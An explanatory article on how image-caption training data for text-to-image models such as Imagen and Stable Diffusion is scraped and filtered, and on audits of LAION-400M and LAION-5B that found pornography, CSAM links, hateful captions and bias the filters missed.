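# Training data for text-to-image models: how image-caption pairs are collected and why harmful content remains

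## Image-caption pairs, how models learn from them, and how filters work

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description into a picture. Well-known examples are Google's Imagen, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly released Stable Diffusion, all from 2022. Developers train these models on image-caption pairs, each made of an image and text meant to describe it. Training takes hundreds of millions of pairs or more, too many to caption by hand, so developers use software to collect most of them from the web. Researchers who searched these collections found pornography, slurs, violent images, private documents and images of child sexual abuse. Developers use filters to remove such material, but the filters miss some of it.

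### From a web page to a training example

A web page displays an image by means of a tag, a short piece of code that gives the browser the image's address. The tag can also carry alt text, which stands in for the image when the browser cannot show it or the reader cannot see it. W3C (2014), the body that sets web standards, gives the case of a person who cannot see a picture and has a speech synthesizer read the text aloud. Here is a tag with an invented file name and an alt text that Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, use as an example:

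`<img src="worker.jpg" alt="Garden center worker selling potted flower">`

A dataset builder's program finds this tag, downloads the photograph from its address and stores it with the six words as a complete training example.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organization, publishes a free archive of web pages about once a month. Most open image-caption datasets start from this archive, so their builders do not need to crawl the web to find the tags. Common Crawl reported 2.14 billion pages in its August 2026 crawl.

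Buschek and Thorp estimate that under 40% of images on the web have alt text. Where it exists, it makes an awkward caption, because people rarely write it to describe a picture to a stranger. Shop owners write it to rank well in search engines, and one site for sharing slide presentations appears to fill it in automatically with the words on the slide. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows examples from a random sample of a Google dataset. One caption, "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg", names the subject of the image among the parts of a file name, while another begins "thumbnail for version as of" and doesn't name the subject at all.

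### How a diffusion model learns from pairs

Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are all diffusion models: they learn to make images by learning to remove noise from them. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, set out the procedure for Imagen. A training step takes one pair, an image x (a grid of numbers) and its caption c, and mixes the image with random static ε:

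z = αx + σε

The numbers α and σ fix the proportions, which vary at random from one example to the next, so that some images are slightly grainy and others are almost pure static. The model receives the noisy image z and the caption, and produces a guess x̂ at the clean image. The training program then computes the squared error

‖x̂(z, c) − x‖²

and nudges the model's parameters so that the error shrinks. For Imagen's main model the Google team did this with 2,048 examples at a time over 2.5 million steps, about five billion noisy examples in all.

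To generate a picture, the program starts with random noise and a user's prompt. The model predicts a clean image, the program uses that prediction to make a slightly less noisy version, and these steps repeat until no noise is left.

Classifier-free guidance gives the caption more weight. During training, developers drop the caption from some examples (typically 10%), so the same model also learns to denoise without one. At generation time, the program predicts the noise both ways and combines the results as w × (prediction with the caption) + (1 − w) × (prediction without it). Setting w above 1 pushes the picture further toward whatever distinguishes images with such a caption from images in general. Saharia and colleagues write that Imagen depends critically on classifier-free guidance.

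This procedure explains why a model reproduces the associations in its data. When the input is almost all static, it reveals little about the picture, so the model has to rely mostly on the caption. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is then close to an average of the training images with such a caption. If most images with "engineer" in the caption show men, the early guesses lean toward a man and the later steps add detail to him. The error formula doesn't take into account whether an association is fair, true or legal.

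The evidence for this is good, at least for gender. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender bias in its training data mostly because it copied the images whose captions named an occupation without mentioning gender. The paper compares generated images of people in 62 occupations (500 images for each occupation and each of four prompts) with training images whose captions name the same occupations. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, and across all occupations the generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split. However, people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected (68% of the female mechanics had a gendered caption, against 30% of the male ones), and the prompts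 contained no gender words. Among training images of engineers whose captions also had none, women made up 10%, the same share as in the generated images. Comparing the output only with images whose captions lacked gender words and resembled the prompts reduced the average gap to 4.35 points.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. Simple counts of how often each gender appeared alongside particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the data. About a third of the bias remains unexplained, so the data are not the only cause.

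### Why hand-written captions gave way to scraping

Early captioned datasets were small because people wrote the captions. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk captioned photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr for the MS-COCO dataset. Their instructions were to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out what might have happened before or after, and not to give anyone a proper name. Five people captioned each image, and the plan was to cover about 330,000 images. Captioning by hand also acted as a filter, because someone had looked at every picture.

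Labor on that scale is expensive. According to *CLIP*, OpenAI's web page introducing the model of that name, more than 25,000 workers labeled the 14 million images in ImageNet, an older dataset with category names instead of captions.

Google's Conceptual Captions dataset, or CC3M, used alt text and software instead of the workers. In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) started from 5 billion images on about a billion English web pages. One set of filters discarded more than 65% of the images for their format, size or shape, or because they triggered pornography or profanity detectors. Text filters kept only about 3% of the alt texts. A third filter discarded a further 60% of candidates because no word of their text matched anything an image classifier had recognized in the picture. Software then rewrote the remaining captions. For example, a caption about Harrison Ford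 and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere became "actors attend the premiere at festival". About 3.3 million pairs remained, fewer than one for every thousand original images. Human raters judged 90.3% of a sample of the captions to be good.

Later teams decided that this was too strict. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) loosened the filters on image shape and caption wording, kept the pornography detectors, and stopped rewriting captions except to replace people's names with a placeholder for privacy. The resulting dataset, CC12M, is about four times larger than CC3M. It has 2,901 mentions of jellyfish, compared with 456 in CC3M, and 212 of mangosteen, compared with none. In a rough check of 100 examples, the share of captions that fit their image well fell to 76.6%.

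OpenAI collected more pairs because existing datasets were too small. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) noted that a collection of 100 million Flickr photos shrank to 15 million once they kept only images with a title or description in real English. They built a private set of 400 million pairs by searching public web sources for text containing any of 500,000 terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. Jia and colleagues at Google then trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion alt-text pairs. They wrote that they were trading quality for scale, and dropped most of CC3M's cleaning steps, though they still removed pornographic images. ALIGN matched or beat OpenAI's model at finding the right image for a caption, which they took as proof that quantity can make up for noise. This is true for that task, because a mismatched caption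 tends to have little effect among a billion others. But a harmful pair whose caption fits is not noise in this sense, and adding more data does not cancel its effect.

Buschek and Thorp measure these sizes by how long a person would need to spend one second looking at each image, working eight hours a day, five days a week.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of the captions | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
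| MS-COCO | 2015 | 330,000 images | Paid workers | 12 working days |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3 million pairs | Alt text, strictly filtered and rewritten | 5 months |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 million pairs | Alt text, looser filters | 1.7 years |
| CLIP's private set | 2021 | 400 million pairs | Web text chosen by search term | 53 years |
| ALIGN's private set | 2021 | 1.8 billion pairs | Alt text, lightly filtered | 240 years |

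For LAION-5B, the open collection of 5.85 billion pairs that followed in 2022, they put the figure at 781 years.

### Embeddings and CLIP's similarity score

Because no person reviewed the pairs, dataset builders needed a program to check whether each caption matched its image, and OpenAI's CLIP became the usual choice. CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Radford and colleagues trained both parts on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training rewarded the model for placing every image near its own caption and far from the other 32,767.

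The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If an image has the embedding (3, 4) and a caption has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A caption at (4, −3) gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, which means no match. Scores for real pairs are much lower than 0.96. Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B, and most of the highest-scoring pairs were pictures of text captioned with the same text.

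In CLIP filtering, a dataset builder picks a cut-off and discards every pair that scores below it. The score measures how well the caption matches the image and does not assess safety. A pornographic photograph with an accurate, explicit caption can pass as easily as the image of the garden center worker.

### Kinds of harmful content

The harmful material in these datasets falls into four kinds, and each calls for different treatment.

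Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so researchers need legal authority to download suspect images to check them, or to collect them to train a detector. No amount of CSAM is acceptable in a dataset, and the right response includes reporting it to the authorities as well as deleting it.

Sexual and violent images of adults are mostly legal, so whether to include them in training data is a matter of judgment. A company that sells an image generator to the public may want none, while someone building a moderation tool needs many examples. Medical illustrations and war photographs are less clear-cut.

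Hateful or demeaning material is often in the text, or in the pairing of text and image. If an ordinary portrait is captioned with a racial slur, a model trained on that pair learns to connect the face with the slur. Milder pairings can also cause harm when there are many of them. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M linked men, and people whom their software labeled Black or Middle Eastern, with crime-related content more often than chance would predict. The racial labels are uncertain, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately. Any single photograph of a man in a courtroom may be good data, so deleting individual pairs is a poor way to correct harm that comes from the proportions.

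Private images and documents pose a different problem. A scanned passport, a résumé or a family snapshot contains nothing offensive, but its use can harm the person in it, who may never have known that the file was public. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether the person consented, which can't be determined from the image alone.

### Kinds of filter

Keyword lists are the simplest filter. The program compares each caption with a list of forbidden words and discards the pair if it finds one. This is fast, takes little computation, and doesn't require downloading the image. But because the program never examines the image, it keeps a violent photograph with the caption "IMG 2041". It also misses misspellings, slang and any language the list leaves out. A list that includes the word "breast" also removes harmless pairs, such as those showing leaflets on cancer screening or recipes for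 chicken.

Hash matching checks images against a list of known illegal ones. A program computes a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint, from each image file and compares it with the fingerprints on the list. Child-protection organizations can share this list without sharing the images. An exact fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel does, so it finds only identical copies, with practically no false alarms. A perceptual fingerprint is computed from the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized or recompressed copy gets nearly the same one, and the program accepts any fingerprint that is close enough. This catches more copies but occasionally flags an unrelated image. Both methods miss illegal images that nobody has yet found and added to the list.

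Of these methods, only trained classifiers can flag a new image for what it shows. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless images, train a model to tell them apart, and use it to score every image in the dataset. The most common score is the NSFW ("not safe for work") score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the chance that an image is sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Many of these classifiers take CLIP embeddings as input because the dataset's builder has already computed them.

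A classifier's accuracy depends on its training examples and its categories. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP sort photographs of faces using labels that included racial categories and words such as "criminal" and "animal". The model put about 32.3% of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the label "child" cut that to 8.7% for the same photographs. A nudity classifier is not designed to flag a passport, and one that looks only at images cannot catch a slur in the caption. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) warned that automated filters would probably miss some harmful images and remove some harmless ones.

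### Recall, precision and the threshold

Those two errors have standard measures. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1. The developer removes every image that scores above 0.5, which takes out 80 of the harmful images and, by mistake, 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of harmful images that the filter catches (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags (198 out of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful (80 out of 278, or 29%). Because harmless images are so much more common, a filter that wrongly flags only 2% of them can still remove more harmless images than harmful ones.

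Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other:

| Remove images scoring above | Harmful images caught | Harmless images removed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 198 | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 95% | 10% | 9% |

No setting in the table eliminates both errors. Only a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other, and even a good classifier makes many errors at web scale. With a billion images in the same proportions, the strictest setting would miss 500,000 harmful images and discard 99 million harmless ones. The harmless images it discards are the ones the classifier scores as similar to harmful images, so if its training examples of sexual content mostly showed women, it will tend to remove more ordinary pictures of women than of men. OpenAI had to correct for this side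 effect in DALL-E 2.

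## LAION-5B: 5.85 billion pairs from a web archive

OpenAI and Google kept the pairs behind CLIP and ALIGN private, so nobody outside the two companies can count what their filters missed. Anyone could examine LAION-5B, which LAION (the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a German non-profit, released in March 2022 with an account of how it was built and a safety score for each image. Unpaid researchers and programmers did the work, and the companies Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a later dataset, recounts that LAION took LAION-5B down in December 2023, after a researcher found links to CSAM in it, and released a version without those links, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

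### The smaller predecessor, LAION-400M

In August 2021 LAION released LAION-400M, a dataset of English image-caption pairs from web pages that Common Crawl had copied between 2014 and 2021. OpenAI had announced CLIP and the first DALL-E that January without publishing their training data. The largest open datasets had around 10 million pairs, too few to match either model. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) thanks friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with" and a Reddit community of data hoarders for helping to run the software.

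In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) reported a final count of 413 million pairs and wrote that CLIP had detected less than 1% of the images as NSFW. They also checked the NSFW tag by hand on 3,456 pairs and found 12 NSFW images. The tag had caught 4 of these and missed 8 (33% recall), and it had wrongly flagged 73 harmless images (5% precision). Schuhmann concluded that NSFW images were too rare for this to be an issue. But 8 missed images in 3,456 works out to nearly a million in the whole dataset, although with so few examples the real number could easily be half or twice that.

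### From 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs

The team assembled LAION-5B between September 2021 and January 2022 by much the same method. To see how it worked, suppose that a bakery's web page contains this tag:

`<img src="rye.jpg" alt="Sliced rye loaf on a wooden board">`

Alongside its copies of web pages, Common Crawl publishes metadata files that list each page's links and image tags. LAION's software read only these files, which is much faster than reading the pages. From every image tag that had alt text, it extracted the image's address and the alt text, which served as the caption.

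Next, a Google program called CLD3 tries to identify the caption's language. It labels the caption as English, another language, or no clear language, which is common for the names of products and places. The rye loaf's caption is labeled English. CLD3 made some large mistakes. Buschek and Thorp counted 34 million captions labeled Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, and found that most of the ones they checked were in English or some other language.

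The link then goes into a database with about 500 million others, where it stays until one of roughly 300 small rented computers downloads the photograph. Each computer takes 10 to 15 minutes to process a batch of 10,000 links, which are chosen at random partly so that no single website receives too many requests at once. At that rate, 300 computers would process 50 billion links in four to six months, which matches the dates Schuhmann and colleagues give.

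Next, the software dropped captions of fewer than 5 characters (such as "logo") and image files smaller than 5 KB. It also dropped extremely large images, which can crash the program that opens them, and any address it had already processed. The loaf example passes, with a caption of 33 characters and a file of, say, 84 KB. Because the check for duplicates compared addresses and not pictures, a photograph that appears at five addresses can enter the dataset five times. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. Deleting one link to a harmful image may therefore leave other links to it in place.

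Finally, a small version of CLIP computes embeddings for the photograph and the caption, and the software discards the pair if their cosine similarity is below 0.28. For captions that are not in English, or whose language is unclear, it uses a multilingual version of CLIP and a cut-off of 0.26. If the loaf and its caption score 0.31, the pair stays. If the baker had captioned the same photograph "Order today for free delivery", the pair might have scored 0.15 and been discarded. This test removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

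LAION didn't keep the images themselves. For each remaining pair, it published the image's address, width and height, the caption, the similarity score, and the estimated probabilities that the image is NSFW and that it has a watermark. For the loaf, those probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.02.

The language labels divide the dataset into three parts. In LAION's announcement, *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets*, Beaumont (2022) gave the share of each part with an NSFW score above 0.5:

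| Part | Pairs | CLIP cut-off | Share flagged as NSFW | Approximate number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 billion | 0.28 | 2.9% | 67 million |
| Over 100 other languages | 2.26 billion | 0.26 | 3.3% | 75 million |
| Language undetermined | 1.27 billion | 0.26 | 3% | 38 million |

Many of the pairs came from a few large sites. Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million from Pinterest (about one in forty), 140 million from the online shop platform Shopify and 72 million from the presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer. These sites host many images, and their alt text tends to match the image well enough to pass the CLIP test.

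### Why CLIP filtering is not a safety filter

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering in a later dataset, describes it as the main filtering step for LAION's data too. The CLIP score measures only how well a caption fits its image, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption passes. The same photograph with the caption "Order today for free delivery" would probably fail, but only because the caption doesn't describe the image.

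A stricter cut-off would have shrunk the dataset without targeting harmful images. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of all pairs scored within 0.01 of the cut-off that applied to them, so raising both cut-offs by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs. The LAION team chose the cut-offs, 0.28 and 0.26, by inspecting test results and judging how well the captions fit the images, so safety played no part in the choice.

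CLIP's own biases also affect which pairs the filter keeps. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier auditors had found images for which CLIP scored a malicious caption higher than a harmless one, so the filter can keep an insult and discard a fair description. The team could not trace this problem to its source because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data.

### Tagging harmful images and leaving them in

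LAION screened for harmful content with a classifier for sexual images, a classifier for other disturbing images, and a filter for illegal images. Only the filter removed anything.

The NSFW classifier detects sexual images. The team gathered about 682,000 training examples, many of them by searching LAION-400M for pictures whose embeddings were close to those of chosen keywords. Drawings and neutral images counted as safe, and three categories of sexual images as unsafe. In a hand-checked test, an early version caught 96.45% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The team then switched to a simpler classifier that takes CLIP embeddings as input. Beaumont reported in the announcement that it correctly classified about 96.1% of a balanced set of 3,000 hand-labeled images.

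The classifier flagged about 3% of LAION-5B, or about 180 million pairs. This is often the only available figure for how much sexual material the dataset has, but it includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the classifier missed. The test on 3,000 images can't show how far off the figure is, because unsafe images are much more common in a balanced test set than in the dataset. The team did not publish a hand check of LAION-5B like the one for LAION-400M.

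The second classifier, Q16, covers a broad range of other disturbing images. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which is about whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening. The most frequent concepts in the captions of the images it flagged included weapons, violence, murder, slavery, racism and hate, as well as more pornography. It can also flag Halloween costumes, zombies and scenes from games and comics. The 3% figure does not include images that only Q16 flagged.

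The LAION-5B paper says the team used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal images but gives no further detail. Schuhmann describes the filter for LAION-400M more fully. The software compared each image's embedding with those of a list of category words, some of them sexual. When at least one of the two closest words was sexual, it dropped the pair if either the caption or the image's embedding suggested a child. Schuhmann looked at some of the discarded pairs and found many harmless ones, which he thought acceptable because the supply of new pairs was so large. This check could not show how many illegal images the filter missed.

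LAION's filtering missed some CSAM. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who found links to CSAM in LAION-5B in 2023. Thiel gave LAION credit for trying but thought that some of its category words made little sense, because they were legal concepts that an image model is unlikely to have learned. He said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image during the crawl if it had worked with a child-protection organization. He was referring to hash matching, which would have caught only images already on a list, but LAION's method could not guarantee catching even those.

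Schuhmann and colleagues deliberately left the remaining offensive material in the dataset. They wanted to encourage research on how to clean datasets, and people who study harmful images or build detectors for them need examples. Because LAION tagged the flagged pairs instead of deleting them, users can also choose their own filters. A developer who thinks 0.5 is too lax can remove everything with an NSFW score above 0.3, while a medical researcher can keep images that the classifier mistook for pornography.

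However, the tags only work if developers use them to filter the data. The default version of LAION-5B included every flagged pair, and Thiel said that the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on flagged images. LAION was also inconsistent about how far to trust the tags, which could easily lead a developer to rely on them too much. The main text of the paper warns users not to rely on them to create a truly safe, "production-ready" subset. An appendix says that the tags remove almost all unsafe search results, which gives confidence that training an image generator on the data "will not result in unexpectedly unsafe images".

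LAION could have made the filtered version the default and given the flagged pairs to researchers who asked for them. This would have served the research purpose nearly as well, but it would have slowed independent audits and let LAION decide who could do them.

### For research only

LAION's main argument for publishing the dataset was that research on large image-text models had become concentrated in a few companies. Those companies collected their data from the web in much the same way, so their private collections probably had similar problems that nobody else could examine. An open dataset let outsiders look for the problems and trace a model's behavior back to them. LAION also put up a search page, now offline, where anyone could check whether the dataset included links to their own pictures. No company offered such a page for its private data.

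The argument has held up fairly well. Critics had already documented pornography and slurs in LAION-400M, and LAION improved its tags in response. Buschek and Thorp, who otherwise criticize LAION, write that it was the only organization in the field to publish its datasets, and that this made their investigation possible.

LAION released LAION-5B openly, but its paper recommends the dataset for academic research only. The paper's datasheet, a form that documents a dataset's origins and limits, states that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model trained on the unmodified dataset into production, because doing so is "neither safe nor responsible".

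Developers have trained commercial models on LAION-5B despite its makers' intentions. According to Buschek and Thorp, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were both trained partly on it, as were perhaps hundreds of other commercial models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* also reports substantial commercial use, and cites this as evidence that people will use a public dataset regardless of what its makers intended.

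LAION had little power to prevent this, and in some ways it helped. It released its list of links and captions under a Creative Commons license that permits commercial use, so the advice had no legal force. Stability AI, a sponsor of the dataset, was also the company behind Stable Diffusion, and the LAION-5B paper presents that model as a sign of the dataset's usefulness. LAION also produced LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive images that, as Buschek and Thorp point out, suited consumer image generators. They call LAION's advice to use the tags responsibly a convenient way to avoid responsibility. That seems too harsh on the volunteers' motives, since they were open about the dataset's faults, but it is a fair description of the result, because LAION left the cleaning to users and many did not do it.

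### A list of links

LAION's web page *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". The team downloaded the images, computed their embeddings and then deleted the images. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images again from their original addresses. LAION supplies a program for this, which can fetch the whole dataset in about a week on ten computers. Copyright is a large part of the reason LAION does not distribute the images itself, since it does not own them and would need permission to share copies. *Public Domain 12M*, a much smaller dataset from 2024, does store its images, which is easier because they are free of copyright.

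Links stop working as websites close or delete files. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried were dead. Thiel told Hendrix that about 30% of those he checked later that year were offline, but he had selected links likely to lead to abuse images, which hosts have more reason to take down. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues could download 98.3 million of 128 million images (77%) from CommonPool, a later dataset drawn from the same web archive. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports almost the same rate, 76.1%, for a larger set of links from that family of datasets.

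As a result, two teams that downloaded the images of LAION-5B a year apart did not train on the same data. A model trained in 2022 may have learned from images that auditors can no longer retrieve, so any count of harmful images based on working links is likely to be too low for models trained early.

Copies of the dataset remain even as its links stop working. In its datasheet, LAION tells people who find sensitive pictures of themselves to ask the website that hosts them to delete the files, and says that this automatically removes them from LAION-5B as well. Deletion does keep the pictures from anyone who downloads the images afterwards, but it doesn't affect companies that already have copies or models that have already trained on them. LAION also accepts requests to delete a link from its list, but says it cannot act on older releases that still circulate by torrent, a way of sharing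 files directly between users.

The arrangement also makes it unclear who should deal with a complaint. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes a person who found their medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. A LAION author replied that this was up to the website that hosted them, because the dataset's compilers "are not hosting any of these images". The reply was accurate, and only the host could take the records off the web, but the dataset had given everyone who downloaded it a link to those records, captioned and ready for training. The legal risk also moves to the user, who downloads and then possesses whatever the links lead to.

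Lee and colleagues note that the owner of a web address can replace the image there, so a later user may download a different image from the one checked when the dataset was built.

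## Imagen: a model withheld after an audit of its training data

Google presented the text-to-image model Imagen in 2022 but did not release it. LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, made up nearly half of its training data. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an audit of LAION-400M, had found pornography, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes in the dataset, and this audit was one of Google's reasons for withholding the model.

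### What Google trained Imagen on

Saharia and colleagues trained Imagen on about 460 million image-caption pairs from Google's internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION. If the training program used all the pairs equally often, it used each one about six times.

The team filtered only a subset of this data for pornographic images, toxic language and noise, and didn't specify which subset, how the filters worked or how much they removed. Google's paper doesn't confirm it, but the unfiltered part may well have been LAION-400M, which Google used to train Parti, another of its 2022 models. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Parti's developers explain that they heavily filtered their main data and then added LAION-400M in a later stage of training. This improved the model but also led it to generate NSFW images in some contexts.

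Cleaning the image-caption pairs would have left part of Imagen unaffected, because its text encoder, which turns prompts into embeddings, is a language model (T5-XXL) that had already been trained on text alone. The team froze the encoder, so training on the pairs changed none of its 4.6 billion parameters. The three models that draw and enlarge the picture have about 3 billion in total. Saharia and colleagues write that such encoders are trained on uncurated web text, and that Imagen therefore inherits the social biases of large language models. If that text mostly describes nurses as women, the embedding for "nurse" may carry that association whatever the pairs show. But the encoder has never processed an image, so Imagen's ability to draw pornographic ones must come from the pairs. Researchers have since tested the encoder's influence by swapping one encoder for another.

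### What harmless searches returned

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They started with LAION's search page, which computed a CLIP embedding for the user's query and showed the images with the closest embeddings. On September 12, 2021, they searched for the ordinary words "big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), and every search returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of female celebrities. The auditors also searched for words such as "CEO", "handsome" and "terrorist", and judged that the results reflected Eurocentric and possibly white-supremacist ideas.

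The search tool could have produced these results even if the dataset had few pornographic images, because a search always returns something and CLIP might rank those images first for "aunty". So the auditors ran a second test without CLIP. They downloaded the captions and image addresses of all 413.9 million pairs, selected the pairs with a given word in the caption, and counted how many of these had at least one of seven terms, including "porn", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or address.

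| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs with a listed term | Of those, pairs that LAION had tagged NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |

Birhane and colleagues took the last column as evidence that LAION's tags were unreliable. The tags for LAION-400M did miss a lot, but the word test is also crude. "Hot" and "adult" have harmless uses, and if the program also counted parts of words, "hot" would match "photo" and "hotel", both common in image addresses. A count for a neutral word such as "teacher" would have shown how often this happens. The auditors picked these three words because searches for them kept returning pornography, so the percentages don't apply to the dataset as a whole. Still, the test makes it unlikely that the search tool was the only problem.

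### How alt text and CLIP scores contributed

The explanation for "aunty" probably lies largely in who writes alt text. Most people who post a family photograph don't write any. The auditors cite a study of 9.2 million tweets in which only 0.1% had it, and another in which even reputable, busy websites supplied it for only about half of their images. Pornographic sites, however, have a commercial reason to caption their pictures with the words people search for. The dataset therefore includes pornographic images with "aunty" in the caption but leaves out most family pictures of aunts. The auditors found that "mom", "nun" and "sister" were also frequent in the captions of explicit images.

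They go further and state that most scrapable images with alt text are pornographic. They give no count to support this, and it is hard to reconcile with LAION's own classifier, which flagged about 3% of LAION-5B.

The auditors also found many harmless images whose captions described the picture but included offensive or sexual terms. To catch such pairs, they recommended filtering images and captions together, as Google had done for CC3M.

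The auditors also showed that CLIP can score an insulting caption higher than an accurate one. They used a photograph of Eileen Collins, the first woman to pilot a space shuttle, in her orange flight suit. A caption that called the picture a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M's cut-off was 0.3, so the filter would have kept only the second. With Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption that described him as a former president fell below the cut-off, while one that called him an illegal president born in Kenya passed.

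The auditors wrote these captions, so we can't tell from them how often the filter scored captions this way. The astronaut test also changed several words at once. "Smiling" and "orange jumpsuit" describe things visible in the photograph, and they may have raised the score more than "housewife" did. Changing only the word "astronaut" would have been a fairer test. But the auditors' main point is that such examples were very easy to produce. CLIP's own developers had also reported that it put photographs of Black people into animal or criminal categories about 14% of the time.

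### Why the auditors opposed withdrawing the dataset

Birhane and colleagues asked LAION to license LAION-400M for research only, rather than retract it. Researchers had kept using other withdrawn image datasets, such as MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, in hundreds of papers because copies were still circulating. The auditors also agreed with LAION that outsiders needed an open dataset to study. LAION did not adopt the research-only license for LAION-5B.

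The auditors doubted that filtering could ever be good enough at this scale, and noted that scraping is much cheaper than cleaning. LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion pairs. ImageNet had fewer than 15 million images, yet its creators took about ten years to recommend removing most of its categories for people, and other researchers largely ignored the recommendation. The auditors also reported nausea and headaches from looking at the images they audited, and had to work away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images.

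### Did hateful text grow with scale?

Two years later, Birhane and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset from the same source was also a more hateful one. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion pairs. From each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets they took 100,000 captions and ran them through pysentimiento, a free text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives every caption three scores between 0 and 1: one for hateful language, one for whether it targets a specific group, and one for aggression. The researchers then calculated what they call the Hate Content Rate:

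rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

For example, a caption claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hate, 0.024 for targeting and 0.449 for aggression. The caption counts because its hate score is above 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
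| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
| Implied number in the whole dataset | 1.2 million | 8 million |

The share of hateful captions rose from 298 in every 100,000 to 344, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure, "nearly 12%", is a deliberately cautious estimate, calculated from the bottom of the larger dataset's confidence interval and the top of the smaller one's. Both percentages are relative increases, not the share of captions that are hateful, which grew by less than 0.05 percentage points.

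The number of such captions grew mostly because the dataset was larger. At the old rate, LAION-2B-en would have had about 6.9 million of them, so the higher rate added only about one million of the 8 million.

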